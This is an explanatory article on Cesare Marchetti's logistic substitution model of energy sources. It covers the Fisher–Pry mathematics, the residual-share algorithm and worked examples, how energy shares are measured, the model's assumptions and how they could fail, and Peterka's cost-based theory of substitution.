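# Logistic substitution models of energy sources: Marchetti's straight-line method and how its forecasts fared

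## Energy sources as competitors for one market: the background

A logistic substitution model of energy describes how one energy source replaces another, using each source's share of total energy use. The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti developed the best-known version in the 1970s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria. He treated wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power as products competing in a single market, and applied a rule that industrial researchers had already tried on steel, turpentine and paint. Under that rule, a new product's share rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which becomes a straight line on a suitably stretched vertical axis.

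With his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic, Marchetti fitted such lines to more than a century of data and extended them far into the twenty-first century. In 1979 they expected a fairly rapid phase-out of coal, a large role for natural gas over the next fifty years, and a negligible one for new sources such as solar energy. Most of those fifty years have passed, so their forecasts can now be compared with what happened, though the comparison depends on what the lines measure.

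### Shares and amounts

Primary energy is energy as it enters the economy: coal, crude oil, natural gas, firewood, the heat of a reactor, and the power of water, wind and sunlight. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, distinguish it from three later stages. Secondary energy is the converted form, such as electricity or petrol. Final energy is what reaches the user, and useful energy is the light or motion the user wanted. Energy is lost at every step. A coal-fired power plant, for example, loses about two-thirds of the coal's energy as waste heat.

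A source's market share, written *f*, is its primary energy divided by the total for all sources in the same year. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), oil provided 201.0 of the 600.3 exajoules supplied worldwide in 2025 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), so its share was 33.5%.

The amount of a fuel that the world burns is its share multiplied by total energy use. Because the total has kept growing, the amount falls only when the share shrinks faster than the total grows. Suppose the total grows by 2% a year, which almost exactly doubles it in 35 years. A source that starts with 40% of 100 units supplies 40 units. If its share halves over the 35 years, it supplies 20% of 200 units, which is still 40. If the share halves again over the next 35 years, the source supplies 10% of 400 units, again 40. If the share instead falls only to 30% over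 the first 35 years, consumption rises by half, to 60 units.

The 2% in this example comes from *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, in which Marchetti (1975) drew a trend line of that slope through about a century of world energy consumption. He found that the data followed the line closely, apart from a large dip around the depression of the 1930s. For the United States he found 3%, and he attributed the difference to its population growing about one percentage point faster than the rest of the world's. Later growth was similar. The Energy Institute reports a sixfold rise in global energy demand over the past 75 years, which works out at about 2.4% a year.

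Marchetti was aware of the distinction. "Phasing out of a source does not necessarily mean reduced production," he remarked, meaning production in absolute terms. He converted his shares back into amounts by multiplying them by a total that grew at 2% a year. He then added up the consumption of each fuel over its whole rise and fall and compared the sum with known resources. He tentatively concluded that the world would not run short of oil, at least if nuclear power kept growing at its then-current rate, but that natural gas might be a problem.

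A fuel's share of the market can fall while its consumption grows, as coal's did in 2025. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that coal use reached a record 166 exajoules that year, 0.7% more than the year before. Total energy supply grew by 1.7%, so coal's share slipped from 27.9% to 27.7%. Record coal consumption therefore doesn't refute a falling line for coal, because the line tracks coal's share. The amount used still matters for carbon emissions and the exhaustion of mines.

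### From a Moscow lecture to a famous chart

Marchetti, a nuclear physicist by training, began work on the model in 1973, according to Gross and Needham (2026) in *Toward a New Energy History*. He worked at IIASA, a think tank founded to bridge the Cold War divide by applying advanced models to global problems. He lectured on his energy model in Moscow in November 1974, and IIASA issued the text as a working paper the following June.

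In the lecture, Marchetti called his starting point "somehow iconoclastic". He proposed that energy sources compete for customers much as brands of soap or steelmaking processes do, so the same rules might apply to them. He had little faith in the elaborate models then in fashion because their long-range forecasts contradicted one another. His own model needed only past market shares. He was inconsistent about whether its results were forecasts. He noted in a caption that the charts illustrated the method and were not intended to predict, but in the text he used them to rule out any sizable contribution from solar energy or fusion before 2050.

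The lecture then became an article of the same title, *Primary energy substitution models*, in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* (Marchetti, 1977). Marchetti proposed using the model to forecast and to check whether the goals that governments and laboratories had set for energy research were realistic.

A much larger study followed, with funding from the Volkswagenwerk Foundation in West Germany. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, drew on 60 data sets and examined about 300 cases. Some covered the whole world, some a single country or group of countries, and some only part of an energy system, such as the fuels that electric utilities burn. IIASA's energy programme had chosen a horizon of about fifty years, and the two researchers thought that conventional models, with their many equations and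 shifting parameters, normally failed over such a long period. They also thought the 1973 oil shock had made the atmosphere too emotional for a sober look at the facts. They described their projections as exploratory and said their real work was finding order in the past.

Marchetti published a further version of the world chart in 1987, which has been popular in later books and lectures. Gross and Needham, who study the chart's reception, date the original to 1977 and rank it among the most iconic in energy history. After 1973, experts in many countries were looking for ways to change their energy supply, and IIASA's ideas spread through Western Europe, North America and the Eastern Bloc. President Jimmy Carter's National Energy Plan of 1977 included a graph of American fuel shifts since 1860. That same year, the West German Social Democrats printed a scenario for the country's energy consumption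 from 1950 to 2100, with bands for hard coal, lignite, gas, oil and nuclear power, and a last band for sun, water and miscellaneous sources.

Gross and Needham assert a strong likeness in assumptions, which is a weaker claim than saying that Carter's planners or the Social Democrats copied Marchetti. The West German graph measures energy in millions of tons of coal equivalent, while Marchetti's shows each source's share. But Carter's planners, the Social Democrats and Marchetti all picture one fuel succeeding another smoothly and regularly, and leave out politics and values. Gross and Needham find the same picture in more recent plans for wind and solar power, including the 2009 proposal by the engineers Mark Jacobson and Mark Delucchi to run the world entirely on renewable energy within twenty years.

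Two of Gross and Needham's criticisms apply less clearly to Marchetti himself. They summarize the message of such charts as a matter of time and the right price, but price had almost no place in his account. He told his Moscow audience that the trends had continued unchanged through wild swings in energy prices, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic doubted that even the price rises after 1973 would alter the pace of substitution. Gross and Needham also object that new energies almost never wholly replace old ones. If this refers to the amount of fuel used, it is compatible with Marchetti's lines, since a fuel can lose share for decades while the world burns as much of it as ever. It becomes an objection to his model if the fuel's share stops falling.

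### What counts as energy

An energy source's share depends on which sources the statistician includes in the total. Leaving out firewood, for example, raises the share of everything else. If wood supplies 20% of all energy and coal 40%, coal's share becomes 50% when wood is excluded. Marchetti wanted wood and farm waste in his totals because coal and oil grew partly by replacing wood. In a series without wood, that switch would appear as new demand.

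The data were poor. Marchetti and Nakicenovic took figures for coal, oil, gas and nuclear power from 1860 to 1974 from a compilation by Schilling and Hildebrandt, and firewood figures from one published by Putnam in 1953. They had no firewood figures for 1950 to 1974 but judged the gap harmless because consumption was fairly small by then. The earlier firewood figures were so smooth that they suspected the statistical offices had made educated guesses, so they fitted the model again without wood. The two sets of curves never differed by more than a few percent of the market. This is reassuring about the shape of the lines for the other fuels, but it does not show that the wood data were accurate.

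Publishers of energy statistics still differ on whether to count firewood. The Energy Institute counts commercially traded fuels plus modern renewables, and so omits the wood that households gather for themselves. The International Energy Agency (IEA) includes it. The definition of primary energy production in its *World energy balances* (2024) covers biofuels and waste, and the agency puts firewood under that heading. This makes the IEA's total larger and the shares of coal, oil and gas somewhat smaller.

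Electricity from sources other than fossil fuels raises a harder problem. A ton of coal has a heat content that anyone can measure before it goes into the furnace. A wind turbine has no fuel, so a statistician must choose a number to put beside the coal. Ritchie and Rosado explain the two usual choices with a plant that generates 100 terawatt-hours of electricity (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours):

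- The substitution method assigns to the electricity the fossil fuel that would have been needed to generate it. At a typical power-plant efficiency of 40%, 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity count as 250.
- The physical energy content method takes the first usable form of energy. For solar panels, wind and hydropower that is the electricity itself, so 100 counts as 100. For a nuclear plant it is the reactor's heat, and at 33% efficiency 100 terawatt-hours of electricity count as about 300.

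IIASA used 33% for nuclear power too. Its world data left out hydropower, but Marchetti and Nakicenovic included it in one analysis of West Germany. There they used the substitution method, which converts hydropower to the fuel a thermal power plant would have needed to generate the same electricity. That method is therefore the closer match for adding wind and solar power to the old charts.

The Energy Institute used the substitution method until 2025, when it switched to physical energy content, as the United Nations recommends and the IEA has long done. The institute now regards its earlier figure as arbitrary because it included conversion losses that never took place. Evans and Nam warn of the opposite distortion, in which fossil fuels get full credit for heat lost through chimneys and exhaust pipes. This makes their contribution, and the task of replacing them, look larger than it is.

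The effect on shares is considerable. In 2025 the world's solar plants generated 2,811 terawatt-hours and its nuclear plants 2,845, almost the same. Under the new rule nuclear power has 5.2% of world energy supply and solar power about 1.7%. Applying both rules to the Energy Institute's data for the year gives these shares:

| Source, world, 2025 | Physical energy content | Substitution at 40% |
|---|---|---|
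| Oil | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Coal | 27.7% | 25.6% |
| Natural gas | 25.1% | 23.2% |
| Nuclear | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Hydropower | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Wind and solar | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| Other renewables | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The second column is approximate. It counts all solar power as photovoltaic and keeps the institute's figure for other renewables, mainly biomass, geothermal energy and biofuels.

Wind and solar power have 3.3% of the market by the physical content method and 7.7% by the substitution method. Marchetti found that a new source needed about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, and at that pace the step from 3.3% to 7.7% takes about nineteen years. Multiplying a small share by the same factor every year shifts the whole line sideways but hardly changes its slope, so the choice of method mainly affects the line's dates, provided that the same method is used throughout. A series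 that switched from substitution to physical content after 2024 would show a sudden drop in the share of wind and solar power caused only by the change in accounting.

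## How the method turns S-curves into straight lines

Marchetti took his rule from two researchers at General Electric. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, looked at pairs of products that do the same job, such as synthetic and natural rubber. They assumed that once the newcomer has a few percent of the market it will go on to take all of it, and that its growth slows in proportion to what is left to take. If *f* is the newcomer's share and *t* is time in years, the Fisher–Pry model is

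(1/f)(df/dt) = α(1 − f)

The left side is the fractional growth rate of the share, so a value of 0.05 means that the share grows by 5% of its current value each year. On the right, 1 − f is the share that the old product still holds, and the constant α depends on the product and the market. Fisher and Pry wrote this constant as 2α, so their α is half the value used here.

If α is 0.046 a year, a new energy source's share grows by about 4.6% a year when it has 1% of the market. The growth rate falls to 2.3% when the source has half the market, and to less than 0.5% when it has 90%. The yearly gain, in percentage points of the whole market, is 0.05 at a 1% share, 1.15 at 50% and 0.4 at 90%. The share therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives the S-shape.

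To solve the equation, put everything containing *f* on one side:

df / [f(1 − f)] = α dt

The fraction 1/[f(1 − f)] equals 1/f + 1/(1 − f), so the left side integrates to ln f − ln(1 − f), where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is

ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β

This is the equation of a straight line with slope α. The constant β (beta) comes from the integration and sets when the substitution happens, with a larger β moving it earlier. Solving for *f* gives back the logistic curve, f = 1/(1 + e^−(αt+β)).

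The quantity f/(1 − f) is the ratio of the new product's share to the old one's, or the new product's odds. A share of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1. Under the Fisher–Pry model, these odds grow by a constant percentage each year. With α at 0.046, they double every 15 years, and they must double between six and seven times for the share to rise from 1% to 50%. The old product's odds are the reciprocal, so their logarithm has the opposite sign and falls along a mirror-image line.

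### Reading the logistic scale

A chart on the logistic scale plots ln(f/(1 − f)) on the vertical axis and usually labels the axis with the shares themselves. The main values are:

| Share | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(f/(1 − f)) | −4.60 | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

The step from 1% to 10% is slightly taller than the step from 10% to 50%. A share of 0% lies infinitely far down and a share of 100% infinitely far up, so a straight line never reaches either. IIASA's charts run from 1% to 99%, so a source still has 1% of the market when its line leaves the bottom of the chart.

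The slope of a line determines how long a source takes to gain market share. As the share grows from 1% to 50%, the line rises from −4.60 to 0, a height of ln 99. At a slope of α, this takes ln(99)/α years, which is the time constant. A time constant of 100 years means that α is about 0.046. In the 1978 version of their study, Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted slopes of 0.0490 for oil and 0.0483 for natural gas in the world market, which give time constants of 94 and 95 years. Substitution could be much faster in single countries. They found a time constant of about 25 years for oil in West Germany and constants of about 50 years for France.

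Fisher and Pry instead measured speed by the "takeover time", the time taken to go from 10% to 90%. This equals 2 ln(9)/α, or 4.39/α, which is about 4% shorter than the time constant for the same slope. The takeover times of their 17 industrial examples ranged from about 8 years, for detergents replacing soap in Japan, to 58 years, for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. A world energy source with a time constant of 100 years has a takeover time of 96 years, longer than any of these examples.

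### A forecast from two points

Two points define a straight line, so two past market shares are enough for a forecast. Suppose a source had 5% of the market in 1900 and 20% in 1935. On the logistic scale these shares are −2.94 and −1.39, so the line rises by 1.56 in 35 years, a slope of about 0.0445 a year. At that slope it takes another 31 years to reach zero, which corresponds to 50% of the market, in about 1966. The same line puts the source at 1% in 1863 and 80% in 1997.

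A straight line needs only two points, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic noted that any further observations serve only to reduce noise. The computer program for the model normally fits a line to all the points in a chosen period by ordinary least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. But it also accepts two points typed in by hand. Nakicenovic used this option for nuclear power in the worked example in his manual, *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979). Nuclear power had passed 1% of the world market only in the last two years of his data. The line through those two observations had a slope of 0.195 a year, which would have taken nuclear power from 1% to 50% in under 24 years. He replaced it with a line through 1% in 1970 and an assumed 6% in 2000, which has a slope of 0.061 a year and reaches 50% in about 2045.

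Forecasts based on small shares are sensitive to small errors in the data. If a source had 1% of the market in 1900 and 2% in 1915, its line reaches 50% in 1998. If the 1915 share should have been 2.5%, the line reaches 50% in 1974. A change of half a percentage point, well within the error of old energy statistics, moves the forecast by 24 years. In the earlier example, with shares of 5% and 20%, changing the first share by a whole point moves the date by only about four years.

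The scale can also make a fit look better than it is. An error of half a unit on the vertical axis always spans about a twentieth of the height between 1% and 99%, but it amounts to about 12 percentage points of the market at a share of 50% and only about one point at a share of 2%. A source near the middle can therefore miss its line by a tenth of the world's energy and still appear to fit well, while a trivial deviation near the bottom is conspicuous. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned readers that the top and bottom of the graphs are very sensitive, but they said less about the middle, where the large sources are.

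Least squares on this scale has the same bias. A miss of one point at a 2% share affects the fitted line about as much as a miss of 12 points at a 50% share, so a source's early years, which are often the worst recorded, strongly influence the slope.

### More than two sources

The Fisher–Pry model describes one newcomer and one incumbent. It fails with several newcomers because each one's share rises toward 100%, so the shares soon add up to more than the whole market. In the 1978 lines for the world, oil reaches 50% in 1973 and gas reaches 50% in 1997, when oil is at 76%. Together the two fuels would have 126% of the market in 1997, before counting any coal or nuclear power.

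Something has to bend. In his Moscow lecture of 1974, Marchetti proposed the rule "first in – first out": the oldest of the growing sources gets whatever the others leave. Marchetti and Nakicenovic developed this into a full algorithm, which divides the life of a source into growth along a straight line, a curved saturation phase, and decline along another straight line. It works as follows:

1. Put the sources in order of age, from the first to enter the market to the last.
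2. For each source, choose a historical period and fit a straight line to its share on the logistic scale. For a source with too little history, assume two points.
3. Find the oldest source that is still growing. Calculate the shares of all the others from their lines, add them up and subtract the sum from 100%. The remainder is the residual share, and it goes to this source.
4. Follow the residual share from year to year on the logistic scale, where its height is y = ln(f/(1 − f)). It leaves its old straight line, reaches a peak and starts to fall. End the saturation phase when the ratio y''/y' reaches its minimum.
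5. From that moment, let the source decline along a straight line with the slope it has just reached.
6. Give the residual share to the next-oldest source, and repeat until the youngest source has it or the forecast period ends.

The ratio in the fourth step, y''/y', measures how quickly the descent is steepening relative to how steep it already is. Here y' is the slope of the curve and y'' is the rate at which the slope changes. Both are negative after the peak, so the ratio is positive. Just past the peak the slope is almost zero and the ratio is very large. The ratio shrinks as the descent becomes steadier, and on a perfectly straight line it would be zero. Later it can rise again, because newer sources reduce the residual by larger and larger amounts. The curve most nearly resembles a straight line where the ratio is at its minimum, so that is a sensible place to attach one. Marchetti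 and Nakicenovic adopted this criterion because it suited a number of past substitutions, and did not derive it from a theory of markets.

Nakicenovic's manual includes a run on world data from 1860 to 1974. The least-squares line for coal had a slope of only 0.0027 a year, practically flat, because coal's share had risen for half of the period and fallen for the rest. The line is useless as a description of coal, but this didn't affect the result because the program used only the sign of its slope. Wood was declining, so coal was the oldest source with a rising line and received the residual from the first year. The program calculated coal's rise, peak and early decline from the lines for wood, oil and gas. In the mid-1950s the residual passed to oil, and coal began to fall along a straight line of its own.

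Marchetti and Nakicenovic ran the world model twice, once with nuclear power at 6% of the market in 2000 and once with it at 10%. The faster nuclear growth greatly reduced the share of natural gas, slightly reduced that of oil and left coal's unchanged. They called the result for coal "very refreshing, if unexpected", given the debate at the time about competition between nuclear power and coal. But the algorithm allowed no other result. Once a source is on its declining line, the equations contain no term through which a newcomer could affect it, so any change in the newcomer's share must come out of the residual, which in those years belonged first to oil and then to gas. The runs therefore could not show whether declining fuels in real energy markets are also unaffected by newcomers.

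### A worked example with three sources

In a hypothetical market, source A is old, B is middle-aged and C is young. In year 0, A has 30% of the market and is declining with a slope of −0.02 a year. C has 1% and is growing with a slope of 0.06, so it will reach 50% in about year 77. B is the oldest source still growing, so it gets the residual, 69%.

| Year | A | B | C | Who has the residual share |
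|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | B |
| 30 | 19.0% | 75.2% | 5.8% | B |
| 60 | 11.4% | 61.6% | 27.0% | B |
| 80 | 8.0% | 36.9% | 55.1% | B |
| 89 | 6.7% | 25.5% | 67.8% | B passes it to C |
| 100 | 5.5% | 14.7% | 79.9% | C |
| 120 | 3.7% | 4.7% | 91.6% | C |

For the first 30 years, A loses share faster than C gains it, and B's share grows by the difference until it peaks at about 75%. Then C gains share faster than A loses it, and B's share starts to fall. The lines for A and C alone determine the date and height of B's peak.

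The ratio y''/y' for B falls from 0.027 in year 60 to 0.0101 in year 80 and reaches its minimum, 0.0088, in about year 89. If B kept the residual, the ratio would climb back to 0.011 by year 100. B's saturation phase therefore ends in year 89, at a share of about 25%. From then on, B keeps the slope it has in that year, −0.062 a year.

C now has the residual share, which begins to fall below C's straight line. In year 120, C has 91.6% of the market, compared with 93.1% on the line. The difference is small because no fourth source is gaining share. If one were, C would peak and then decline.

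B cannot keep the residual indefinitely, because A is declining slowly and C is growing fast, so their lines eventually add up to more than the whole market. By year 140 they total 100.4%, which would leave B with −0.4%. With the handover in year 89, B instead has 1.4% in year 140 and C has 96.1%.

The ratio's minimum is shallow, with values in years 87 and 90 (both 0.0089) barely above the lowest. This has little effect on B's decline in the example, because B's slope changes only from −0.061 to −0.063 over those years. But the end of a saturation phase is therefore a convention of the method, and its date on the charts gives no reason to expect an event in the energy market at that time.

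### The kink at 2 to 3%

The algorithm takes the slopes of young sources as given, and these are the hardest to measure. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that a new source tends to grow unusually fast at first because it depends on outside capital, which they called an "investment in faith". After a pause it has to support itself, and then it grows more slowly. On the logistic scale, the early points form a steep line and the later points form a flatter one. The change of slope, or kink, usually comes when the source has 2 or 3% of the market. The forecasting rule is therefore to discard the points before the kink and fit the line to those after it.

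Without such a rule, the method could produce absurd forecasts. In the United Kingdom, natural gas went from 1% of the energy market in 1968 to 10% in 1970. A line through those two points has a slope of 1.2 a year and would have put gas at half of the British market before the end of 1972. Marchetti and Nakicenovic saw a kink in 1970 and used only the points after 1969.

That kink came at 10%, far above the usual level. They found the same in other countries and allowed for faster early growth of gas in general, up to about a tenth of the market. They explained this by the existing networks. British towns already had pipes for gas made mainly from coal, and natural gas took these over. Suppliers needed new trunk pipelines, but the last and most scattered part of the system was in place. Once natural gas had filled the old pipes, it faced the same obstacles as any other new source. For France,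 where gas rose very quickly to about 7%, they suggested heavy outside support, perhaps from the state, but said they had not verified this.

Existing pipes are a plausible explanation for the fast start of gas. The explanation could be tested, since it implies that gas should start more slowly in places that had no town gas. Marchetti and Nakicenovic did not make that comparison. They called their explanation one of several possibilities and said that the behaviour of gas deserved further study.

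A forecaster can see a kink only after it has happened. A source with 2% of the market and a steep line may be about to slow down, may have slowed down already, or may, like gas, keep going to 10%. West German gas was such a case. Its line showed no kink and implied a time constant of 15 years, which Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought suspiciously short. They used the steep line anyway but warned that a later kink would mean they had overestimated gas.

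When no kink had appeared, Marchetti and Nakicenovic usually used the time constant of earlier substitutions in the same market, assuming that the newcomer would eventually grow about as fast as its predecessors. This replaces a measurement with a judgement that can greatly change the forecast. In American electricity generation, nuclear power had grown quickly since before it reached 1% of the market, and its line had no kink. They drew one chart with the steep line and another that assumed a kink before 1980. The assumed kink cut nuclear power's forecast share of the fuel used for electricity in 2000 by more than half, to about 30%.

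## What the method assumes, and the economic theory offered for it

Marchetti and Nakicenovic's forecasts depend on several assumptions about how energy markets behave. Most can be checked, because a false one would bend the lines in a particular way.

### The assumptions, and how each could fail

Marchetti treated all energy sources as interchangeable goods in one market, although a petrol engine, for example, can't run on coal. If heating, transport and electricity are separate markets, a source could take over one of them quickly and gain no share in the others. Its overall line would then be steep at first and flat later. Marchetti left open how to classify a plant that makes synthetic gas from coal, since it both buys coal and sells gas. He admitted that the curves would become ambiguous if converting one fuel into another became important.

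Each source also has to keep the same slope throughout its rise, which takes about a century in the world market. If substitution were speeding up, the lines would curve upward, but Marchetti found no such curve. He suggested that people feel technical change is accelerating because more changes are under way at once, each at its old slow pace. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suspected the energy system of having "a schedule, a will, and a clock" because the pattern was so regular.

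The method assumes that only one source saturates at a time, partly because the algorithm can give the residual share to only one source. If oil has the residual and gas also slows down when it should still be growing along its line, the line overstates gas's share and the calculated share of oil is too low.

The method assumes that a source in decline never recovers and that new sources do not affect it. The declining source's line would flatten or turn upward if it recovered, and would steepen after new sources arrived if they hurt it.

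The method assumes that prices, reserves and politics do not change the slopes of the lines. Otherwise, the lines would bend at the date of a war, a price shock or a new policy. The only real departures Marchetti saw in the American data came from coal strikes, and the old trend soon resumed. Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that reserves could not be decisive because oil had gained on coal while coal was still abundant, as coal had earlier gained on wood. They also pointed out that substitution had stayed smooth for over a century while political moods changed often and drastically. They guessed that the prices of competing fuels quickly adjust to each other after a shock, but said this needed deeper study.

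The argument about reserves shows only that plentiful reserves don't protect an old fuel from decline. A growing fuel could still run short. Marchetti himself appealed to scarcity when he ran the American model with a moratorium on nuclear power until 2000 and objected that the result was incompatible with the available resources.

Finally, the method assumes that each substitution runs to completion unless a newer source interrupts it. When Marchetti ran the American model with no nuclear power and no later source, natural gas ended up supplying all of the country's energy, a result he called absurd. World data could not test this assumption for growing sources, because a newer source had always interrupted their growth. According to Marchetti and Nakicenovic, no source gets beyond 60 or 70% of the world market.

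The assumption that a newcomer eventually takes the whole market fails if part of the market is locked, meaning that the newcomer cannot take it. If a quarter of the market is locked, for example, the newcomer follows a logistic curve toward 75%. On the logistic scale, the curve's slope is still 98% of its initial value at a market share of 5%, and 92% at 20%. The bend becomes clear only later, and at a share of 50% the slope is down to two-thirds of its initial value. A straight line fitted to the early years would therefore fit well but wrongly predict a complete takeover.

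Rubber may be an example. Fisher and Pry's line for the United States put synthetic rubber at half of the market in 1956, with a takeover time of 58 years, so natural rubber should have fallen to 10% by 1985. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts natural rubber at about 25% of the rubber used in industry, though its figure may not refer to the American market alone. A locked segment can also open to competition. Meegama's *The Influence of Price Factors in the Competition between Natural and Synthetic Rubber* described uses for which one kind of rubber was clearly better than the other. Natural rubber held out longest in heavy-duty truck and aircraft tyres, until research produced synthetics that could compete there.

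The method also cannot predict when a new source will enter the market, so the forecaster has to add it by hand. Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought this did little harm to world forecasts over fifty years because, with a time constant of 100 years, a source that has 1% of the market today will have only about 9% in fifty years. They advised more caution for West Germany, where time constants were 20 to 30 years. Their conclusion about the world market depends on the assumption of constant rates, since a newcomer that grew much faster than its predecessors could make a fifty-year forecast wrong.

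### "Laws work or don't work"

When Marchetti first showed his curves to colleagues, some told him to find an explanation before using them. He thought this demand was wrong in principle. "Laws work or don't work," he replied in his Moscow lecture, arguing that the only reason to accept a rule as a law is that it passes all sorts of tests. He used thermodynamics as his example. Physicists can derive its laws from the motion of molecules, but the laws are based on measurements of large-scale quantities and would hold without the derivation.

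Marchetti was right that a rule can be reliable before anyone can explain it. But physicists can repeat the experiments behind thermodynamics under conditions they choose, whereas nobody can rerun the history of energy use. The Czechoslovak researcher V. Peterka, who worked on the theory of substitution at IIASA, treated the historical data as a single run of a process whose past situations never recur. The 300 or so cases that Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined don't remove this difficulty, because they are far from independent. Many cover the same fuels in the same decades, and the national markets are parts of the world market.

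Without an explanation it is also hard to decide when the rule has failed. Marchetti described strikes as disturbances whose effects "healed". If a fuel stays off its line for ten years, this could be a longer disturbance or the end of the trend, and the rule provides no way to tell which. A theory could provide one if it specified the conditions that keep the line straight. Wolf Häfele, the head of IIASA's energy programme, conceded part of this in his preface to *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters* (Spinrad, 1980). He wrote that without a theoretical basis it had been impossible to argue rigorously that future substitutions would follow the same rules.

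Marchetti's standard requires only that a law pass tests, so his law has no other support if the lines fail. The shares of the energy sources since 1974 provide such a test, on data that he could not have seen.

IIASA looked for explanations, and in 1978 Peterka and Fleck set out two theories in the second volume of the study for the Volkswagenwerk Foundation. F. Fleck, then a doctoral student at Karlsruhe, described the spread of a technology as social learning, the overall result of many small, unconnected decisions. It resembles the spread of flu, where each infection has its own cause but the total follows a regular curve. This theory yields logistic curves, but a forecaster can measure its parameters only after the substitution has begun. Peterka's theory derives the slopes from costs, so in principle a forecaster could calculate them in advance.

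### Peterka's theory: growth paid for out of earnings

Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, set out to find the general law that Marchetti's "first in – first out" rule approximated. He began with the budget of an industry that produces energy from source *i*:

kᵢ(dPᵢ/dt) = Pᵢ(p − cᵢ) + qᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the yearly output, kᵢ is the capital needed to add one unit to it, and p is the market price. The cost of producing a unit, including wear on existing equipment, is cᵢ, and qᵢ is capital from outside the industry. The left side is what the industry spends on expansion, and the right side is its profit plus any outside capital.

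Peterka then made three simplifications:

- An established industry pays for its own growth, so qᵢ is zero. Only a newcomer needs outside capital to get started.
- All producers sell at the same price. If customers will pay more for one product, as many do for the comfort of oil heating over coal, the extra amount counts as a reduction in its cost.
- Every source needs the same capital, k, per unit of new output.

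Dividing the equation by kPᵢ gives the growth rate of source *i*:

(1/Pᵢ)(dPᵢ/dt) = (p − cᵢ)/k

Suppose a unit of new yearly output takes $100 of capital, and source A costs $12 a unit to produce and source B $7. At a price of $13, A earns $1 a unit and grows by 1% a year, while B earns $6 and grows by 6%. If the price rises to $15, A grows by 3% and B by 8%. B grows five percentage points faster in both cases, because a change in price changes both growth rates equally.

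The same subtraction works for any two sources *i* and *j*. The ratio of their outputs is also the ratio of their market shares, so

ln(fⱼ/fᵢ) = [(cᵢ − cⱼ)/k]t + constant

The logarithm of the ratio of two shares is therefore linear in time if the cost difference and k stay constant. With only two sources, fⱼ/fᵢ equals f/(1 − f), and the equation becomes the Fisher–Pry model. Its slope α is the cost difference divided by the capital requirement. In the example, α is 0.05 a year, which gives a time constant of 92 years, close to those Marchetti and Nakicenovic found for the world market.

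In Peterka's model, the slopes depend on cost differences between producers, so swings in energy prices might not change the slopes, but only if they affect all producers equally. A tax on coal or a rise in the cost of drilling for oil would change a cost difference and therefore a slope. Politics can enter the model through such changes, and Peterka hoped that planners would use the model to control substitutions.

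The theory also assumes that differences in profit stay constant for very long periods, which the IIASA team acknowledged was perhaps its weak point. Peterka partly answered this by arguing that production costs and capital requirements both tend to fall as an industry gains experience, so their ratio may change less than either does. Short-term fluctuations also matter little, because the position of the line depends on the average cost difference over the whole period.

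The IIASA team also proposed working backward from the regular curves to infer steady cost trends. This can suggest what to look for, but it cannot confirm the theory, because the theory was meant to explain those same curves. An independent test would need a century of cost data for every fuel, and Peterka himself wondered what the capital requirement of firewood could mean.

Peterka's third simplification, that competitors need equal capital, matters less than it seems. If their capital requirements differ, the growth of the whole market enters the equations and the shares no longer have a simple formula. Peterka therefore calculated cases with two competitors numerically, with one needing between half and twice as much capital as the other. The result on the logistic scale was still nearly a straight line between shares of about 10% and 90%.

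### Why several competitors do not give straight lines

For more than two sources, Peterka combined the equation for pairs with the condition that all shares add up to 100%. If fᵢ₀ and fⱼ₀ are the shares at time zero, the share of source *i* is

fᵢ(t) = 1 / [1 + Σ (fⱼ₀/fᵢ₀) e^((cᵢ − cⱼ)t/k)]

where the sum runs over all the other sources *j*. The same result is easier to interpret as a rate of change:

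dfᵢ/dt = fᵢ(c̄ − cᵢ)/k

In this equation, c̄ is the average production cost in the market, weighted by each source's share. A source gains share while its cost is below this average. As cheaper sources spread, the average falls, and a source whose own cost has not changed eventually costs more than the average and starts to lose share. The equation therefore produces a source's rise, peak and decline without a residual share or a separate rule for saturation.

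The logistic scale shows the ratio of a source's share, f, to the combined share of all its rivals, 1 − f. In Peterka's model, the slope of ln(f/(1 − f)) is the rivals' average cost minus the source's own cost, all divided by k. With a single rival, that average is constant, so the line is straight. With two or more rivals, the cheaper ones make up a growing part of the competition, so the rivals' average cost falls and the curve of every source bends downward throughout its life.

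Adding a third source, C, with a cost of $2 to the earlier example shows the difference:

| | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A (cost $12) | 90.8% | 42.3% | 2.6% |
| Share of B (cost $7) | 9.1% | 51.5% | 39.2% |
| Share of C (cost $2) | 0.1% | 6.3% | 58.2% |
| ln(B/A) | −2.30 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| ln(C/B) | −4.61 | −2.11 | 0.39 |
| ln(f/(1 − f)) for A | 2.29 | −0.31 | −3.61 |
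| ln(f/(1 − f)) for B | −2.30 | 0.06 | −0.44 |

Both ratios between sources rise by 2.5 in each half-century, so they plot as straight lines. On the logistic scale, B rises by 2.4 in the first fifty years and falls by 0.5 in the next fifty, while A falls by 2.6 and then by 3.3. A declines faster in the second period because C has arrived. This contradicts Marchetti and Nakicenovic's assumption that newcomers do not affect a declining source. Their straight lines approximate Peterka's curves well only while one rival holds most of the remaining market.

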